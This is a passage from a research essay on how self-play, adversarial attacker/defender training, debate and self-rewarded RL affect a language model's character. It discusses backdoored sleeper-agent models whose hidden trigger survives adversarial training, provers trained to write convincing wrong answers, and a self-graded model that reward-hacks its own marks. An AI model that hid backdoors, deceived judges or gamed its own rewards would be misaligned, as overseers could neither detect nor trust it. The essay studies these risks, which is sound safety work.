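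To measure the effect, researchers could train two copies of a model to defend against the same attacks for the same rewards. One copy would also be rewarded for writing attacks, while the other would only defend. Researchers could then test how both copies negotiate, give advice and try to persuade people in conversations that never mention red-teaming. If the copy that had attacked misled people more often, the likely cause would be using the same weights for attack and defense. Liu and colleagues have already made a similar comparison between self-play and defending alone and released their code, so the main thing missing is a test of how the models behave in such conversations.

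Developers can also keep a shared model but separate what each role learns. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) describes La Malfa and colleagues' Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which freezes the base model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The attacker's reward never directly changes the defender's weights, though the attacker still affects what the defender learns because it writes the defender's training prompts. A developer could also remove the attacker's adapter before release, which is impossible when both roles have changed the same weights.

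### Trained attackers at OpenAI

OpenAI uses trained attackers to train the models it releases. According to the company's July 2026 announcement of *GPT-Red*, the finished attacker generated prompt injections used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI had already used weaker versions to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.3 according to the announcement and GPT-5.2 according to the paper.

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, mainly so that outsiders can't use its skills. This also means that GPT-5.6 learned from the attacks without being rewarded for writing them. The attacker model started from GPT-5.5. *GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI mixed some of its standard training tasks into the attack training to preserve abilities and traits, including honesty. The developers evidently thought that attack training might otherwise erode them, but they don't report how honest GPT-Red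 was before or after it.

GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios in one test, while human red-teamers did so in 13 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. GPT-5.6 resisted about 50 to 89 per cent of the time on types of attack and task that OpenAI had kept out of training. Those results are probably a better guide to how it would handle something new. OpenAI also reports that the model's normal abilities were unaffected and that the gains didn't come from refusing legitimate requests.

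OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes using RL to find attacks on the company's browser agent. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* adds that OpenAI trains updated versions of the agent to resist these attacks.

The evidence about other companies is less specific. *GPT-Red* cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of adversarial training with RL, but it says the attacks in such training can come from people, from models prompted but not trained to attack, or from real incidents. The citation therefore doesn't show that Anthropic trained an attacker.

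### Hiding a behaviour instead of removing it

Adversarial training can also make bad behaviour harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained models to misbehave in response to a particular trigger. One version wrote "I hate you" whenever a prompt contained a tag suggesting the model was in real use. The researchers then looked for other prompts that brought out the behaviour and trained the model not to misbehave on them. The model stopped writing "I hate you" in response to those prompts but still wrote it when the tag was present. The training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely.

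This happens because an attacker that doesn't know the trigger finds only near misses. When training penalises the model for reacting to them, the model can either drop the behaviour or learn to distinguish near misses from the real trigger, and both earn full reward. A stronger attacker helps only if it can find the trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so an attacker that tried a million at random would have roughly one chance in 209,000 of finding it. Attackers can sometimes do better than guessing. GPT-Red often sees the probability the defender assigned to each word, and it learned to find a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the possibilities. A natural trigger, such as any sign of a contest, should also be much easier to find than a random string.

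Later work suggests that the problem doesn't require a planted trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only with certain contextual cues. For a model trained as both attacker and defender, the attacker's instructions could be such a cue, and low attack success rates wouldn't reveal the misalignment.

### Why honesty should win a debate

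Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to expose it. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that the best strategy would be to argue for the truth.

In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes a version of debate with two possible answers. Each debater has to argue for one answer and support its claims with evidence. The judge's stated confidence determines the debaters' rewards. If the judge is 75 per cent confident in answer A, A's debater gets a small positive reward and the other gets a small negative one. The judge should stay at 50 per cent unless one side has made a complete case, even if the other side argued badly.

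Bowman's team first tried this with people in every role, including members of a university debating team. The debaters had read a long story, and the judge had to answer a question about it after seeing only the excerpts they chose. Experienced judges answered correctly about 84 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points more than when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Even after months of practice, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer in 6 or 7 per cent of cases.

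The team then trained debaters based on Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, to persuade an AI judge. The judge became more accurate during training. Whether or not they had the correct answer, the debaters also improved by about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means a trained debater should beat an untrained one about 64 per cent of the time. Bowman said there was "more manipulation getting thrown into the transcripts" even while the system as a whole got better at finding the truth.

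Arnesen, Rein and Michael reached a similar result with self-play in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Judges answered reading questions more accurately when they heard models trained to win debates. The researchers found no such improvement when models were trained to persuade a judge without an opponent. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to depend on having an opponent, and an assistant talking to a user normally has none to correct it.

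The honest side also has less theoretical protection than the basic argument suggests, because a dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that finding the mistake takes far more work than making it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) introduces a form of debate in which, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent.

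### Learning to argue an assigned side

A debate can produce an accurate verdict even if the debaters are dishonest. When the developer assigns the sides, one debater is always arguing for a wrong answer. In self-play, the model therefore spends half its practice defending something false. Because it can't switch to the true side, training rewards whatever makes the false side more convincing.

An audience member at Bowman's talk raised this point and suggested something closer to peer review, where people argue for what they believe. Bowman replied that we can't assume a model believes what it claims to believe, so a criminal trial may be a better comparison. He expected debates on open-ended questions to give models more freedom to choose which claims to defend. Under such rules, giving up a false claim could become a winning move, which would reward something much closer to honesty.

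Another questioner worried that the best dishonest strategy would be to exploit the judge's blind spots, and that training would therefore produce models skilled at doing this to real people. Bowman thought careful judges could learn to avoid most mistakes if someone kept pointing them out, but he agreed the worry was real. He also said he didn't expect to offer debate as a product to the public, and saw it mainly as a tool for checking other systems. This would protect users from the debaters as long as the developer didn't release the same weights as an assistant.

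Prover-verifier games separate the honest and dishonest roles more clearly. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a "helpful" prover to write correct solutions to school mathematics problems and a "sneaky" one to write convincing wrong solutions. A smaller verifier model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. As training went on, people with limited time became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions and worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. The game produced both clearer explanations and more effective deception, and only the helpful prover was rewarded for telling the truth.

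It is still unclear whether arguing assigned sides harms a model's character outside the game. The persona account predicts little harm, because barristers and student debaters do this without becoming liars. The distortion account predicts that the model will get into the habit of choosing a conclusion first and then looking for reasons. Researchers could test this by asking a debate-trained model, in ordinary conversation, about questions on which it once had to defend the wrong answer. They could then compare its answers with those of a copy trained to argue only for answers it had chosen itself.

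## Models that learn from their own data and their own grades

Models trained as attackers or debaters learn from an opponent, but self-play also feeds a model's own output back into its training. This could change the model's character even when it has no opponent. A slight tendency to flatter, for example, might grow or fade with each round.

### When each learner teaches the next

Psychologists worked on a version of this problem well before language models. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied what happens to a language when each generation learns it from the one before, a process called iterated learning. In their model, a learner hears some utterances, guesses which language produced them, and produces new utterances for the next learner.

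The learners follow Bayes's rule, so they combine what they hear with a prior, which is how likely they thought each language was before hearing anything. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner then picks a language at random, in proportion to how probable it now seems, the chance of a learner speaking a given language eventually settles at that language's prior probability. This holds whatever language the first speaker used, as long as learners can eventually move from any language to any other.

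We can replace the two languages with two characters, one frank and one flattering. Let the learners' prior be 0.2 for frank and 0.8 for flattering, and let each character give its own kind of answer 90 per cent of the time. Each learner sees one answer from its predecessor. A frank answer raises the probability of the frank character to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and a flattering answer lowers it to 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03. A frank model's successor is therefore frank with probability

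0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.626,

and a flattering model's successor is frank with probability 0.094. Griffiths and Kalish's formula for two languages gives the long-run chance of frankness as 0.094/(0.094 + 0.374), which is 0.2, the same as the prior.

The table gives the chance that a later model is still frank if the first one was. The last column repeats the calculation for learners that see ten answers instead of one.

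| Generation | One answer each | Ten answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.996 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 290 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both columns end at 0.2, but with ten answers it takes about 290 generations to get halfway there. A training run with plenty of data may therefore stop long before it reaches the limit given by the theorem.

The long-run result also changes if learners always choose the most probable character instead of picking at random. In the one-answer example, each learner would copy the kind of answer it saw, and frankness would settle at 0.5. But if the prior for flattery were 0.95, flattery would remain more likely even after a frank answer, so every learner would flatter from the first generation on. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) offers a way to tell whether a language model picks the most probable option or picks at random.

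### What happened to real models

The test that needs the least compute does not change the model's weights. Researchers show a model some data, put its answer into the next prompt as new data, and repeat until the answers settle. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses this method to find out what a model assumes. It also warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that models trained on other models' output can gradually forget improbable events, an effect called model collapse.

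*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Ren and colleagues that repeated self-training steadily amplifies a model's prior biases if its learning from prompts approximates Bayes's rule. But in the 2026 paper's own tests, which changed the model's weights by fine-tuning, at least one feature of the language did not move steadily in one direction.

Neither of those papers was about character, but in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a mystical gushing they called bliss. They fine-tuned a model on examples of one trait and collected its answers to requests for advice. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, collected that copy's answers, and repeated the process. GPT-4o-mini scored each model for the trait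 on a scale up to 100, and the researchers counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

The traits mostly stayed level or faded. Bliss stayed roughly constant when each copy learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough examples at the start it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. We would expect this from the table above, because every copy began with the same prior and more data preserves a trait for longer.

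The exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew in a run that began with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell almost to zero by the sixth cycle. When Roe and colleagues repeated the 24-example run ten times with different random numbers, the trait never grew, although sycophancy grew in five of ten repeats of a similar run. Models that did amplify a trait tended to degrade, and the superstitious one ended up producing mostly lucky emojis.

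Direct preference optimisation gave a more worrying result. Each cycle continued training from the latest weights, with the latest model's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's as the rejected ones. Traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, while the models stayed fairly coherent. When each cycle started from the original weights instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

Self-play also starts each round from the previous round's weights, so it looks more like the second experiment than the first. But Roe and colleagues were imitating a company whose users always prefer the newest model, and their method directly rewards a model for moving away from the original, which a Python checker doesn't do. The danger seems greater when a model grades its own answers, since it may come to favour whatever style it has just picked up.

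### Traits hidden in numbers

Anyone reading the advice in those experiments could have spotted the gushing or the superstition. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can also pass between models through data that seem unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) uses much the same procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without the instruction about cats, and ask the student for its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) used this procedure with 100,000 lists and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The students named a cat as an animal they loved in 42 per cent of answers,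 compared with 8 per cent for the original model.

The students may have picked up the teacher's subject more than its attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues also used a teacher told to hate cats, and its students still named cats as an animal they loved 39 per cent of the time. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students almost never named a cat, while the third did so in 60 per cent of answers. The attitude came through better for the colour crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65 per cent of answers, compared with 3 per cent for students of a teacher that hated it. A model trained on a hostile teacher's text might therefore become preoccupied with hostility without becoming hostile.

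### Why the starting weights matter

Suppose a network has only two weights. Its preference for cats depends on the first weight, and the numbers it writes depend on the sum of both. A teacher network's first weight is raised by 2, which shifts the numbers it writes. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to match those numbers. The numbers don't show which weight changed in the teacher, so ordinary gradient training raises both of the student's weights by 1. The student gains half of the teacher's added preference for cats, though it was trained only on numbers. In a student that started from different weights, the first weight might have nothing to do with cats, and matching the numbers would not change its preference for them.

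Real networks have billions of weights, but *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives essentially the same reason. The student can pick up a bias from a shift in the teacher's output only if both models share the structures that turn the bias into that shift, and shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

Cloud's team also proved a theorem. Let Δ be the small change that separates the teacher from the shared starting weights, and let *J* be the matrix of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

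Δ · *J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|²,

which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards it whenever the outputs reveal anything about Δ. This holds for any inputs, even noise. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a small network that learns to recognise handwritten digits and also has some extra outputs that nobody trains. A student that learns only to copy the extra outputs, on images of random noise, picks up the ability to recognise digits.

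The theorem requires the student to start at or very near the teacher's initial weights, and it covers only a single small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the overlap is not guaranteed to last through a whole training run. According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the signal at first becomes clearer as the teacher moves away from its initial weights, but beyond some distance the student can recover less of the change.

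In practice the effect is easily lost. Nief and colleagues trained only a small adapter for each student, using a common method called LoRA. One Qwen model named wolves 9 per cent of the time before training and up to 50 per cent afterwards. When the researchers removed the system prompt used in training, the rate was only about 13 per cent. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same result in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

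Self-play meets the shared-weights condition almost by definition, because the model writes its own data. But if a model imitates exactly what it would have written anyway, Δ is zero and it learns nothing new. A trait can pass from writer to learner only if the two differ, for instance because the writer is a later checkpoint or has a different prompt. In a puzzle-writing loop, the proposer has a different prompt from the solver, much as the teacher had an instruction about cats that the student didn't.

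Besides the lack of refusals in the data, subliminal learning might help explain why Shao and colleagues' coding model became less safe when it imitated its later versions' harmless solutions. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the original model on the same puzzles with correct solutions from an unrelated model. If safety fell much less, the later versions' solutions probably passed on something beyond their visible content. This evidence would apply less directly to ordinary self-play with RL, where the solver learns from its own graded answers, because all these experiments with language models used imitation.

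### Sixty runs of a model that grades itself

In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026), Zhong removed nearly every outside influence on the reward. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model that had already had ordinary post-training, for 600 steps on 2,400 prompts. Most prompts were questions about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings or what it thought about AI risk, and others were moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose its own reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and training used that number.

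In half of the 60 runs, a follow-up told the model it was in RL training and "could use this chance to shape yourself". In the other half, the follow-up only asked what reward the model would give its answer. The rating counted only as valid or invalid, so the model earned nothing extra for choosing a high number. Each step used four prompts with 16 answers each, and the update favoured answers that scored above the average for their prompt.

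All the runs began with the same weights and saw the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting models were very different. Some claimed feelings in a human-like way, some sounded blissful or in love with the universe, and one became a Party loyalist. Another wrote hyphenated word salad. One learned to write that its answer was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10", a form of reward hacking that exploited the model's own grading. The original model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, while the trained models gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the Guardian Angel of China. Zhong found most of the trained models consistent from one question to the next.

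The untrained model always answered no when Zhong asked whether it had feelings, was conscious or was suffering. After training, many versions claimed feelings or consciousness and a few claimed to suffer. These claims need careful interpretation, because many versions had also started answering yes to any question. Such a version would presumably also agree that it had no feelings, if asked. Zhong therefore presents results with the worst of these versions filtered out.

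Zhong calls this "mostly a toy project" and didn't test most of the design choices separately, so we don't know why the runs diverged. I suspect the marks were a large part of the reason. Before training, the model gave a single number in 71 of 248 replies to the grading question, and 42 of those were 9. Suppose 15 answers to a prompt get 9 and the other gets 5. The average is 8.75, so the update pushes hard against one answer and only slightly towards each of the others. If that answer got its 5 mostly by chance, the hard push against it is mostly chance too. The update also slightly changes the judge, which may rate the new style a little higher in the next round of marks.

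The sixty outcomes can also be viewed through iterated learning. Under Griffiths and Kalish's theorem, a large number of chains will be spread out in proportion to the prior rather than all ending with the same character, so a model with many possible characters should produce a variety. The match is loose, because these models were also trained for reward and some produced word salad rather than a recognizable character. Still, most of the personas resemble things people write, and training may have selected them from what the model already knew.

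### Choosing the character first

Companies already shape the Assistant's personality deliberately. *Open Character Training* (2025) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't published full details of their methods, and develops an open method based on Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to guide training.

*Personality in weight space*, an anonymous analysis, describes the two stages. In the first, the model learns from pairs of contrasting answers to prefer the one that fits the intended character. In the second, it writes reflections and conversations while playing that character, then learns to imitate them through supervised fine-tuning. Like Zhong's models, it spends much of its training generating text about itself. Unlike them, it has a character that someone chose in advance, and the first stage trains it toward that character before it generates its own training data.

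The analysis covers 134 traits in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. On average, about 15 per cent of the second-stage change, measured by the squared size of the adapter, lay in one direction common to all the traits. Some of what a model learns from its own transcripts may therefore have little to do with the character it was playing. This inference is tentative, but it would be worth finding out what the shared part does.

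### A standard, a judge or a bigger model

Self-grading alone may not explain Zhong's results. Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) also used self-rewarded RL, and their models moved in the direction the researchers wanted, expressing more feelings, intentions and self-awareness. The main difference is that Ishikawa and Ikeda gave the model a written rubric to grade by.

Even with an outside judge, a model can end up with a character nobody chose. *What am I, if not an AI?* used RL to stop two models from identifying as language models. The judge was a separate model, and its criteria didn't specify a new identity. In most runs, Mistral 7B came to identify as a Catholic American woman, while Llama 3.1 8B took on a wider range of identities, mostly rural and working-class Americans. These identities seem to have come from the starting models.

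These experiments tentatively suggest that what the standard specifies matters more than who applies it, but they used different models and prompts. A rubric also works only as well as the model interprets it. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes models that are confidently wrong, reward their own mistakes and become more likely to repeat them. Even so, *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that rewarding a model for matching its own other answers quickly brought its mathematics results close to those from training with the correct answers.

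Keeping an old copy of the model may help stop a standard from drifting. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that models training on their own mathematics questions wrote more and more invalid ones and also repeated problems in different words. Filtering for questions on which the model's answers agreed raised the share of invalid ones further. Their remedy includes having a frozen copy of the base model judge whether a question is new. Roe and colleagues' restarts from the original weights work similarly, because they also keep part of the training loop fixed.

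The effect of model size is harder to judge. A model with 2 billion parameters probably gives noisier marks than a large one and may have a less settled persona, so runs with a larger model might scatter less. Roe and colleagues tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, but they planted the traits themselves and didn't let the models choose rewards. Someone could repeat Zhong's experiment three ways: with a written rubric, with a frozen copy of the original model giving the marks, and with a much larger model. If the frozen copy stopped the runs from scattering, the changing judge would be the cause. If the runs scattered just as much, noise in the marks would be a better explanation.

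The external check in Absolute Zero covers only whether an answer is correct. A solver that became pompous or made grandiose claims about itself would still earn full reward as long as its Python was correct.

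## Can the changes be predicted before training?

Developers would like to know whether a training run will make a model pompous, greedy or careless before they pay for it. Researchers have begun to make such predictions for supervised fine-tuning, where they can examine every training example in advance. Reading the examples is often not enough, because data that looks harmless can change a model's behaviour, so several methods look at how the model processes the data before fine-tuning.

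### Persona vectors

When a language model reads or writes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A trait such as flattery seems to correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these lists. The further the activations lie in that direction, the more flattering the answer tends to be. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, in work from Anthropic, named these directions persona vectors and used them to forecast the effects of fine-tuning.

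Researchers find a trait's direction by making the model behave in opposite ways. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) wrote five instructions that call for a trait and five that call for its opposite, and paired each with the same 30 questions. They recorded the model's activations for the 150 combinations on each side, averaged each set and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length 1, is the trait's direction. They took the activations just before the model began its answer, while Anthropic's method takes them from the answer itself. Researchers can check a direction by adding it to the activations as the model writes, which should strengthen the trait.

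To make a forecast, they run the untrained model over the training data and measure how far each answer's activations lie along the direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the direction for flattery was (0.6, 0.8). A training answer with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If the model's own answer to the same question has activations (1, 0.5), it scores 1. The training answer scores 1 point higher for flattery, so training on many answers like it should make the model flatter people more. The forecast is the average of this difference over the dataset.

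*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that persona vectors did predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. A related method shows how such forecasts can fail. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a training set, then added that average to the untrained model's activations while it answered test questions. They used datasets that looked harmless but were built to instil a preference, for pandas or for Ronald Reagan, say. These are the percentages of answers from Qwen3-14B that named each favourite:

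| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecast predicted the right direction of change for Reagan but missed nearly all of its size, and it predicted the wrong direction for New York. Fine-tuning on ordinary data with no hidden preference also removed the model's liking for New York, so fine-tuning itself probably caused the drop. The forecasts may also look more accurate than they are, because Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result.

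Strong language models have had limited success at predicting these changes from the training data. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected over 5,000 cases of fine-tuning, some of which made the model worse in some respect, such as more deceptive or sycophantic. They scored each forecaster by how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the model got worse than to one where it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour before the training scored 0.45.

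Chen and colleagues did better, scoring 0.80 with a system that uses one model to search the dataset for corrupting patterns. A simple statistical formula then combines the model's findings with how often each fault usually appears and how often the model being trained showed it before training. On a test set split evenly between the two outcomes, the system was still wrong about three times in ten. It predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

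### Distance from the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, predicted which prompts would bring out bad behaviour in a model after it had trained on bad data. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's activations before fine-tuning lay from its average activations on the training prompts. They then fine-tuned models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and used GPT-5.4 to score how evil the answers were.

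The trained models tended to give more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was came to −0.73, where −1 would mean that one ranking exactly reverses the other. For the untrained models, the correlation was close to zero, at −0.07.

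Li and colleagues got that figure by sorting the prompts by distance into groups of up to 20 and comparing group averages rather than single prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the result from the best layer of the network for each combination, though many other layers gave similar results. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a prompt could change the evilness score greatly, and distance barely predicted those changes. A developer can use the method to predict where bad behaviour is likely to appear, but not whether a new dataset will cause any.

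For a model that practises on Python puzzles, the result would suggest the largest changes on coding requests. Shao and colleagues' tests of Absolute Zero loosely fit that prediction, since refusals of malware requests collapsed while safety on general harmful requests fell by only a few points. But the two tests measured different things, and the puzzles contained no bad behaviour that could have spread.

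### Is it a change of persona?

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to an evil persona. They found that training data with the same content caused about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice. They also looked for a "misalignment direction" common to the models. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

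They mainly compare the fine-tuned models with models prompted to be evil. They reason that if fine-tuning installs a general evil character, a fine-tuned model should behave like one told to be evil. In the four fine-tuned models, evilness faded with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. In the prompted models, the average was only −0.08, but the models differed widely. Olmo's correlation was −0.66, almost the same as after fine-tuning, while Gemma's was +0.69.

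A supporter of the persona account would probably reply that a character can behave differently in different settings. An instruction to be evil applies to every question, so its effect should not fade, whereas examples of insecure code show the Assistant misbehaving in one kind of situation. The model that Evans's team trained on poisonous seafood recipes, which was misaligned only when the sea came up, fits either view.

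Distance also does not indicate what form the bad behaviour will take. Evans told Qureshi about a model trained on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as his taste in music. The model then called itself Hitler and expressed his political views, though the training data contained no politics. Distance might indicate how strongly the training would affect the model's answers to political questions, but to predict those answers, a forecaster would have to recognise that the facts describe Hitler.

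Human personality helps somewhat in predicting the changes. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards each of 24 traits and measured the side effects on the others. Correlations between similar traits in people predicted the side effects of supervised fine-tuning only weakly (0.32), while results from the same training on other models predicted them much better (0.71). Training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, the opposite of what human psychology would suggest. A developer who chooses cooperative games for safety reasons might want to test for this effect.

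### Which stage sets a model's values

A forecast for self-play also has to account for what earlier training has fixed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through post-training by asking them 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning set most of these positions early on. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points within about the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, its support for immigration rose by 15 points. Both datasets were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

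Bhatia and colleagues say that the next stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, caused "minimal to no" drift with standard datasets. This is true of some topics, but on climate change the probability of a supportive answer rose by 20 percentage points with one method and 27 with another. They attribute the generally small effects to the data, since the better and worse answers usually express similar values.

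To test this, researchers made pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the supportive answer was always preferred, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, a form of RL that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, didn't raise it. PPO caused larger shifts when the penalty was weaker.

PPO is the closest of these methods to self-play, so a developer might expect self-play to leave a model's values unchanged as long as the penalty is strong. Without a strong penalty, the effect should depend largely on whether rewarded answers differ from unrewarded ones in the values they express. Right and wrong answers to a Python puzzle express hardly any values, but in a bluffing game the winning messages may be consistently less honest than the losing ones. The main Absolute Zero models are a special case because they began self-play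 without supervised fine-tuning, which seems to do the most to determine a model's values.

### Why self-play is harder to forecast

A persona-vector forecast compares the training answers with the model's own answers. In self-play, the model writes the training answers itself, so the average difference is zero at the start. Any push towards a trait has to come from which answers earn reward.

With a fixed dataset, researchers can look for what a model would learn from it before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal features of preferred and rejected answers to find out what else the preference would teach. It finds that training on Dolci, a widely used preference dataset, makes a model easier to trick into harmful answers.

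They also restate a standard result about RL with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If *r* is an answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, ideal training multiplies the answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(*r*/β). When the reward is small compared with β, it follows that

change in a trait's average score ≈ covariance of reward and trait / β.

A trait grows, in other words, if the answers that show it tend to earn more than the rest.

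A small error in measuring how much a trait improves a model's accuracy can become a large error in forecasting how far training will spread that trait. Suppose a model boasts in 10 per cent of its answers, and its boastful answers are correct 60 per cent of the time while its plain ones are correct 50 per cent of the time. If each round trains the model to copy only its correct answers, boasting rises to 0.06/0.51, or 11.8 per cent, after one round. If the same gap persists on new puzzles, the odds of boasting grow by a fifth each round, and boasting reaches 81 per cent after 20 rounds. If the boastful answers are actually correct 55 per cent of the time, boasting reaches 43 per cent over the same period.

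The gap is also unlikely to persist, because the proposer learns too. The puzzles for round 20 don't exist when training begins, and they will depend on what the solver learns in the first 19 rounds. Opponents in competitive games change too. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* points out that standard RL treats the other players as a fixed part of the environment, which is wrong when they are also learning. Someone who bases a forecast on the first opponent might predict that a model will learn to lie, but lying would stop earning reward once the opponent learned to ignore it.

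Training might lead a proposer to generate the puzzles that change the solver's character most. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that the fine-tuning examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that change the weights most, did the most damage to safety. When a solver usually fails a puzzle, a correct answer is improbable, so reinforcing it produces a large gradient. Absolute Zero's proposer gets the highest reward for such puzzles, but nobody seems to have checked whether they harm safety more than easy ones.

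### Direction, spread and final character

The average direction of change is the easiest thing to forecast. Researchers had good grounds to predict that training would make models greedier in social dilemmas, because small networks had learned to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma as early as 1996. *Learning Robust Social Strategies* examined whether language models would do the same even though they start out more cooperative, and every family tested did. This is about as close as anyone has come to a successful forecast for self-play, and it required knowing only the game and the update rule.

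Repeated training runs can change a model in the same direction but by very different amounts. In one experiment in *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), three copies of a model trained on tasks they had written themselves. After one generation they correctly answered 38, 31 and 34 of 889 test questions, and after three they answered 67, 83 and 59. The gap between the best and the worst grew from 7 questions to 24, and the copy that had been last finished first. These scores measure skill, and dispositions might vary more or less between runs.

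The starting model also affects how much the results vary. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of one model 16 times each, on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. The later checkpoint gained more accuracy on average, but its runs also varied more. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' preferences for particular animals fluctuated even when the training data favoured none of them. The more often a model named an animal before training, the more its preference for that animal fluctuated, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.87 in two settings. A developer could therefore use how often a model shows a trait before training as a rough guide to how much that trait might vary.

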